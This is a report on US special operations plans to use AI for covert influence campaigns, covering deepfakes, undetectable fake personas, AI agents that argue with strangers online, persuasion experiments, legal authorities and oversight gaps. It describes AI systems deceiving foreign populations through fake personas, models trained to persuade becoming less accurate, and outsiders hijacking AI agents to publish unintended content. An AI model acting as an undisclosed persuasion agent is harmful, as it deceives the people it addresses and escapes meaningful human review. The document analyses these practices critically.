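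John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer who teaches at the Naval War College, replied to the 2023 report in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He was not surprised that SOCOM was exploring deepfakes, since it coordinates the military's internet-based information operations and often tries new technology first. Deception is lawful in war, and deepfakes might save lives if, for example, a commander agreed to appear in fake videos that place him in several locations at once, or planners faked a speech by a terrorist leader to deter recruits.

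This is a good answer to the claim that deepfakes are always illegitimate, but Tramazzo did not extend it to peacetime. He wrote that below the threshold of armed conflict, the risk of "information chaos" outweighs any benefit, and the military should tell the truth. He also sorted deepfakes into five categories and suggested a military use for four of them. The fifth category, fake people and events, includes JSOC's personas, and all his examples of it were Russian or Chinese.

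Tramazzo therefore supports only part of what SOCOM requested. The 2022 list was not limited to wartime use, and the campaigns against China's vaccines and in Latin America were aimed at people in countries the United States was not fighting. He agrees with Meserole about operations like those.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the current head of SOCOM, has described the same danger. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that he told a special operations conference in Honolulu in August 2026 that simple AI tools were destroying leaders' confidence in digital information. His staff had played tricks on him with deepfakes that outsiders probably could not have spotted. He was talking about hostile actors, and recommended exposing their behaviour early and credibly. But Bradley led JSOC in 2024, when it asked for undetectable fake people.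 If SOCOM wants foreign audiences to believe it when it exposes other countries' fakes, it has a practical reason, apart from any moral one, not to be caught making its own.

### Necessity

William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that China and Russia already run large-scale influence campaigns with AI, and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". RAND is a research organisation that does much work for the Pentagon.

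The best-known Chinese example is GoLaxy, which began as software for playing the board game Go. According to *New York Times* reporting summarised by The Intercept, it can scan social media, write propaganda for particular audiences and quickly answer opposing views. These functions closely resemble the ones SOCOM has requested. The *Times* also reported that GoLaxy had taken part in influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and gathered data on members of Congress. Some of the evidence about its capabilities comes from the company's private claims, which may be exaggerated.

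Iran's 2026 conflict with the United States strengthened the argument about speed. Small Wars Journal (2026) described how Iran spread altered satellite pictures of American bases and AI-made images of damage to the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* within hours of real events. One post claiming that an American carrier had sunk drew eight million views. A team that needs a day to approve a reply will respond too late to most such posts.

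Khlaaf replied to Marcellino that offensive and defensive uses of these systems are "two sides of the same coin". A tool that can flood a debate with answers to Chinese propaganda can flood it with American propaganda just as easily, so a defensive motive doesn't limit what the military does with it. SOCOM's wording supports this, because it wanted to "control narratives", and it could pursue that aim and target critics even if no foreign government had lied first.

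Marcellino is probably right that people working by hand can't keep up with automated propaganda, but the response doesn't have to be covert. The *Times* opinion essay that publicised GoLaxy called for the United States to map and counter foreign AI propaganda. The best reply to a rumour that a carrier has been sunk is a current picture of the carrier from a source that people trust. AI could help find the rumour and get the picture out within minutes, without using fake personas.

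### Soldiers and civilians

How worrying this deception is depends largely on who is being fooled. Andrew Lohn, a former director for emerging technology on the National Security Council, told The Intercept that he would not worry much if foreign soldiers expected a helicopter raid on Wednesday morning when the real one was coming by boat on Tuesday night. Armies have long misled each other this way, and the deception ends with the operation.

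*Pentagon wants to use AI-generated 'personalities' for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) describes a September 2026 Pentagon request to small businesses for a system that hides troops' "digital exhaust", the location data and device numbers that phones give off. An enemy can use such data to work out where a headquarters is or when a mission is about to start. AI "personas" would produce phone signals that look like the routines of real people. This military use of AI deception would target an enemy's surveillance software rather than civilians. The Defense Department's small-business program issued the request, and nothing in it links it to SOCOM.

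Most of the MISO requests fall on the other side of Lohn's line because they concern populations rather than armies. A false belief about a vaccine or a government can persist in a population after the campaign that planted it ends. "Digital deception" in the 2022 list could include misleading an army, but the devices to be hijacked belong to a local population, and the 2025 simulations model whole societies. General Richard Clarke, who then led SOCOM, described a similar aim in 2020, when he said AI would be needed to understand "how the population is thinking".

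### Does AI propaganda persuade?

Experiments suggest that AI-generated propaganda can persuade people, at least when they read it. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on 8,221 American adults. The researchers had the model write articles making the same claims as six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia. Among people who read no article, 24.4 percent agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version.

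Newer work has tested persuasion through conversation, which is closer to what SOCOM's agents would do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate, which is a problem for a military that wants to be both convincing and truthful.

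*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, 2025) studied a real campaign, run through a website with Russian links, before and after the site began using a language model to rewrite news articles. With the model, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

Emerson Brooking, the former Pentagon adviser who later criticised La Tilde, told The Intercept in 2025 that "AI tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective." He thought Russia's automated program was not very good. OpenAI had found in May 2024 that none of the foreign influence campaigns using its tools had been particularly successful. Brooking also warned that a language model asked about a complex and little-studied country will tend to give planners the answers they want. Khlaaf added that outsiders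 can hijack AI agents and make them publish things their owners never intended.

Models have improved a great deal since then, so clumsy writing is now a weaker objection. The warning about flattery still applies, particularly to the simulated societies. Models have the least training data about places where few people write online, and the military also has few experts on those places who could notice that a simulation was wrong.

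CENTCOM's personas failed because hardly anyone saw their posts, and the experiments leave out that problem. Researchers pay or recruit people to read an article or talk to a chatbot, whereas a real audience can scroll past. Agents that reply to other people's posts might partly get around this, because a popular post's audience can also see the replies under it. Laboratory experiments can't show whether strangers would then read the replies and change their minds.

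## Who authorises and checks these operations

US law allows the military to run secret influence campaigns abroad, even in countries where it is not fighting, but forbids it to aim them at Americans. Within those limits, the commanders who run the campaigns have most of the control. Congress usually hears about a campaign only after it has begun. In 2023 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the center had no standards for its online work and that nobody had enough authority to enforce any.

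### What the law permits

The main legal text is section 1631 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. It appears in the U.S. Code as a note to the section titled *Principal Information Operations Advisor*. In it, Congress "affirms" that the Secretary of Defense may conduct military operations in the information environment, including clandestine ones, to defend the United States, its allies and American interests. These operations can take place "short of hostilities" and away from any fighting, and their permitted purposes include influence. A campaign in the Philippines or Colombia can therefore be lawful without an armed conflict there.

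Under section 1631, an operation is clandestine if the intent is that it "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The President or the Secretary of Defense must authorise it. Congress classed these operations as "traditional military activities", which exempts them from the rules on covert action, the legal category that covers most secret CIA attempts to influence events abroad. Those rules require a written finding signed by the President, so the CIA would need one to run a network of personas, but the military does not.

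Congress added that nothing in the section limits or expands the Secretary's authority. Strictly speaking, the section created no new power, but it gave military lawyers a clear text to cite for a power the Pentagon already claimed. A Lawfare commentary compared the section to the legal framework Congress had built for military cyber operations, and said Congress was now "following that same script" for information operations.

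Congress passed a general ban on domestic propaganda in 2009. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*, section 2241a of title 10, bars the department from spending money on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless another law specifically authorises it. In December 2022 Congress added a rule for MISO, section 398 of the U.S. Code, which prohibits spending on clandestine MISO "designed to influence" American political processes, policies or opinions, or media that American organisations produce for Americans.

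Both bans depend on purpose, so the military has probably broken neither if an American happens to read and believe an article meant for Peruvians. The 2022 ban also covers only clandestine operations, and a site like Al-Fassel, which discloses its government funding, may not legally count as clandestine. The Intercept made a similar point about La Tilde, whose small notice lets the government say it technically informed readers.

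### Who approves a campaign

Combatant commanders approve MISO plans. Pentagon directive 3600.01 makes these four-star officers the principal authorities for information operations, according to papers the House Armed Services Committee published in June 2026. A CENTCOM campaign run from the center would therefore need approval from CENTCOM's commander rather than the center's director. A clandestine campaign also needs authority from the Secretary of Defense or the President, but they may give it by approving a broad military plan that includes the campaign as a small part.

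It is much harder to establish who approved a particular campaign. DiResta could not find out who approved the seven news sites that GDIT advertises, and La Tilde's approval is also unclear because Southern Command denies any association with it. SOCOM is itself a combatant command, so its commander could have approved the site, but there is no public evidence of that.

Joe Wilson, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, thinks the officers who approve these operations may be too senior. In June 2026 he proposed an amendment to the next defense bill that would make the Pentagon study whether colonels and Navy captains could approve "tactical" information operations. He argued that four-star commanders are responsible for everything their forces do and can't respond as fast as online debate requires. He also acknowledged legal and diplomatic risks in the amendment.

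The vaccine campaign is a reason for caution about this idea. A general had pressed for that campaign, so high rank was not much of a safeguard. But a colonel responsible for one campaign is even less likely than a general to weigh its effects on diplomacy or health, and has more reason to want it to go ahead.

### What Congress hears

The Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours after a command begins a new MISO plan or changes the scope of an existing one. Under section 398, the notice describes the plan's objectives, audience, tactics, personnel, cost and expected duration. The committees also receive an annual list of plans and a quarterly briefing that covers all clandestine information operations, command by command. If a clandestine operation leaks, the Pentagon is supposed to tell them promptly.

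Lawmakers can cut off funding for a campaign they dislike, as they did with SOCOM's old news sites. But they are notified after the campaign has started, and the notice describes a plan rather than the posts. "Counter Chinese influence in Southeast Asia" could sound unobjectionable in a notice even if the posts called a vaccine fake. The notices are not public, so voters can't tell whether anyone objected.

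A provision in the House's fiscal 2020 defense bill required SOCOM to report on the center's activities every year, according to the Information Professionals Association's *Interesting sections of the recently passed House NDAA*. In December 2022 Congress ordered an inventory of every part of the Defense Department that conducts influence operations through cyberspace, which suggests that lawmakers were not sure they had a complete list.

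Reporting rules work only if the Pentagon complies, and the House Armed Services Committee evidently doubts that it is receiving everything it should. Its defense bill for fiscal 2027, *H.R. 8800*, would withhold a quarter of the travel money for the Secretary's office until the Pentagon certifies that it has handed over certain "execute orders", which start military operations. The provision is not specifically about MISO.

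The fiscal 2026 act added a check on contractors. By 18 December 2026, the Secretary must have a database of companies that support clandestine activities and certify to Congress that it is working, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law. The House version, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838*, also covered subcontractors. It let the Secretary leave a company out of the database for security reasons if Congress received an explanation within seven days.

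The database's stated purposes are to keep clandestine activities from interfering with each other and to assess the risk of exposure. It could help the Pentagon notice when one contractor leaves the same traces on several commands' websites, but it wouldn't help anyone judge whether an article is true or a campaign is wise.

Some of the lawmakers who oversee SOCOM also want it to adopt AI faster. Another of the June 2026 amendments, from Arizona Republican Abraham Hamadeh, would require SOCOM to brief the committee by January 2027 on AI tools that map a population's moods and forecast its behaviour. In the amendment, Hamadeh calls the current tools "fragmented, slow, and too coarse".

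### The 2022 review

The strongest known objection to the fake personas came from within the government. In September 2022, a few weeks after researchers described the accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed, Ellen Nakashima reported in the Washington Post's *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations* that the Pentagon was auditing its secret information warfare. Colin Kahl, then Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, had told the commands to account for all their online psychological operations by October. According to The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare*, the White House, the State Department and some people in the Pentagon had raised concerns about the tactics.

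According to DiResta, officials feared that fake personas and platform manipulation could damage American credibility even when the message was true. Someone who discovers that CENTCOM ran a friendly Iraqi account has a reason to distrust other American sources, including an embassy that posts under its own name. Real Iraqis who hold the same opinions may also suffer, because their opponents can accuse them of being fake personas run by the US.

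A senior defense official argued against ending the secret work, telling the Post that "ceding an entire domain to an adversary would be unwise", but said the military needed "stronger policy guardrails", according to AlterNet's *Pentagon demands audit of fake social media accounts used in psychological operations* (2022). Pentagon spokesman Pat Ryder publicly confirmed the review but would not confirm or deny that the military ran the accounts, Malay Mail (2022) reported. He told reporters that such activities had to comply with US law and department policy, and that the Pentagon was "committed to enforcing those safeguards", according to Arab News.

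The Pentagon has not published the review's results. The best account of any change comes from Reuters' 2024 investigation of the vaccine campaign, in which a senior defense official said the Pentagon had withdrawn parts of a 2019 order that let commanders bypass US ambassadors when they ran psychological operations. The new rules required commanders to work closely with American diplomats in the target country and restricted messages aimed at whole populations. It is unclear whether Hegseth has kept these rules. If he has, they are probably the most important safeguard to come out of this period, because an ambassador can object before a campaign begins.

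Other possible consequences are harder to connect to the review. In March 2023 the Defense Policy Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, spent two days on how well military information operations fitted with the rest of the government's influence work. The Department of Defense's *Closed Meeting Report of the Defense Policy Board* lists speakers from the State Department and the CIA. The foreword to the Department of Defense's (2023) information strategy, published later that year, calls for "swiftly and seamlessly synchronizing" its operations, which sounds more like speeding up this work than restraining it.

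DiResta suggests that the newer news sites, which rely on paid advertising instead of fake supporters, may reflect what the review changed. The timing fits, since Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News began publishing in 2023. But JSOC was asking for undetectable fake people a year later, so at least one part of the military was still interested in personas.

### The inspector general's evaluation

In June 2023 the DoD Inspector General completed an evaluation of the center. The full report is secret. According to the public summary, the center met the combatant commanders' "basic needs" for internet-based MISO, but it did not provide some important capabilities in new technology and cybersecurity and could not support operations around the clock. The evaluators blamed unfilled and abolished government posts, which also left too few people to oversee the work.

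More seriously, the evaluators found that the center had no standards for conducting WebOps and no way to enforce any. They linked this to "compromises", but the public text omits the passage that explained what those were. The word could refer to operations that outsiders detected or to shortcuts in how teams worked. The first reading is plausible because careless methods had already exposed CENTCOM's personas.

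Offices well above the center shared responsibility for the missing standards. The inspector general found that the Pentagon's policy and intelligence offices had neither provided enough policy on WebOps nor actively overseen them. The Assistant Secretary of Defense for special operations had not given anyone enough authority to make the teams comply. A CENTCOM team, for example, answered to CENTCOM, so the center's staff could not make it change its methods.

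The funding process made this worse, because the center's core had to compete for money with the teams it served, and the Pentagon's ranking system favoured operations over support. A new campaign would therefore tend to be funded ahead of better cybersecurity for all the campaigns, even if the cybersecurity did more to keep them from being exposed.

The inspector general recommended that the Under Secretary for Policy do three things:

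- define MISO and who has authority over it;
- set limits for non-attributed operations;
- create a quality check for those operations and for MISO "series", the sets of related messages aimed at one audience.

The Assistant Secretary was to establish WebOps standards, a way to enforce them and a funding mechanism for the core. In 2019 Congress had already told the Pentagon to appoint a principal adviser on information operations, whose duties would include issuing standards for when the military should acknowledge its operations. More than three years later, the inspector general was still asking for basic limits on unacknowledged operations.

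Kahl's policy office agreed with the recommendations addressed to it and to the Assistant Secretary but did not explain what it would do about them. They were left unresolved because the inspector general's rules require a plan as well as agreement. A separate recommendation was also left unresolved because the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security did not reply, and the inspector general asked for an answer within 30 days. It is a little odd that the office that had ordered the 2022 review could not describe its next steps nine months later.

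Little is known about what happened afterwards. Government records still list at least one classified recommendation to the policy office as open. Hegseth's December 2025 memorandum defined psychological operations by their foreign audiences, which partly meets the request for a definition. No new public policy sets limits for non-attributed work, though the Pentagon may have issued classified rules.

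### Human oversight at machine speed

In 2025, The Intercept asked SOCOM about its request for AI agents that argue online. Spokesman Dan Lessard said that SOCOM develops and uses AI under the department's "Responsible AI framework", which he said requires "human oversight and decision-making", and that its internet-based MISO does "not target the American public".

The framework grew out of five ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. One is that personnel should use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which doesn't specify whether a person must approve each message. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he promised a more hard-nosed idea of responsible AI and told the department to use models without supplier limits on lawful military uses. The 2020 principles may still apply, but Lessard's description may no longer match the current rules.

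Even under the old framework, "human oversight" could mean very different things for a system that replies to strangers in real time. In the strictest version, a person reads every reply before it goes out. A reviewer spending one minute on each could approve 480 in an eight-hour shift, so 10,000 replies a day would take about 21 full-time reviewers. That is possible, but waiting for approval would bring back much of the delay the software was supposed to remove.

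In a looser system, a commander would approve the subject, audience and limits of a campaign, and the AI agents would write within them. Staff would check a sample of posts and stop the program if something went wrong. People would still make the main decisions, but the reply to a particular Peruvian student would come from software alone. Lessard's statement is compatible with either system.

The looser form of oversight requires three things the inspector general found missing at the center: standards for judging a sample of posts, the authority to halt another command's campaign, and staff on duty when the audience is online. In 2023 the center could not support nonstop operations, and if an agent goes wrong at breakfast time in Baghdad, it is the middle of the night in Tampa. SOCOM may have fixed these problems since, but it has not said so publicly.

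### How the messages reach Americans

Lessard's second assurance is easier to test, and the evidence mostly supports it. The Meta advertisements that DiResta found for Al-Fassel and Kontur Novosti targeted foreign countries and regions. Entorno Diario's operators apparently did not pay to promote its English posts. Publishing in English also doesn't prove that a site targets Americans. La Tilde plans sections for Guyana and Jamaica, where English is the official language, and BlueShift News advertised an article on Indian lunar traditions, presumably to Indians.

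Messages can still reach Americans who were not targeted. More than 40 million people in the United States speak Spanish at home, and La Tilde has praised the capture of Maduro, an issue Americans vote on. Targeting controls who sees an advertisement, but anyone can open the website or forward the link to a relative in the United States. Filipino Americans could also read the Tagalog posts against China's vaccine.

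Congress made the principal adviser on information operations responsible for a "rigorous risk management process" to reduce Americans' exposure to material intended only for foreigners. This is realistic for a website or an advertisement. AI agents would make it harder because they would reply to individual accounts, and an account that posts in Spanish or Arabic often gives no reliable sign of its owner's nationality.

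The 2025 request for messages tailored to the military's critics is a more direct problem. Using an undisclosed military agent to try to change an American researcher's mind would probably break the 2022 ban on clandestine MISO designed to influence "the opinions of United States persons". To stay within the law, SOCOM would need a reliable way to exclude Americans before the software sent any messages.
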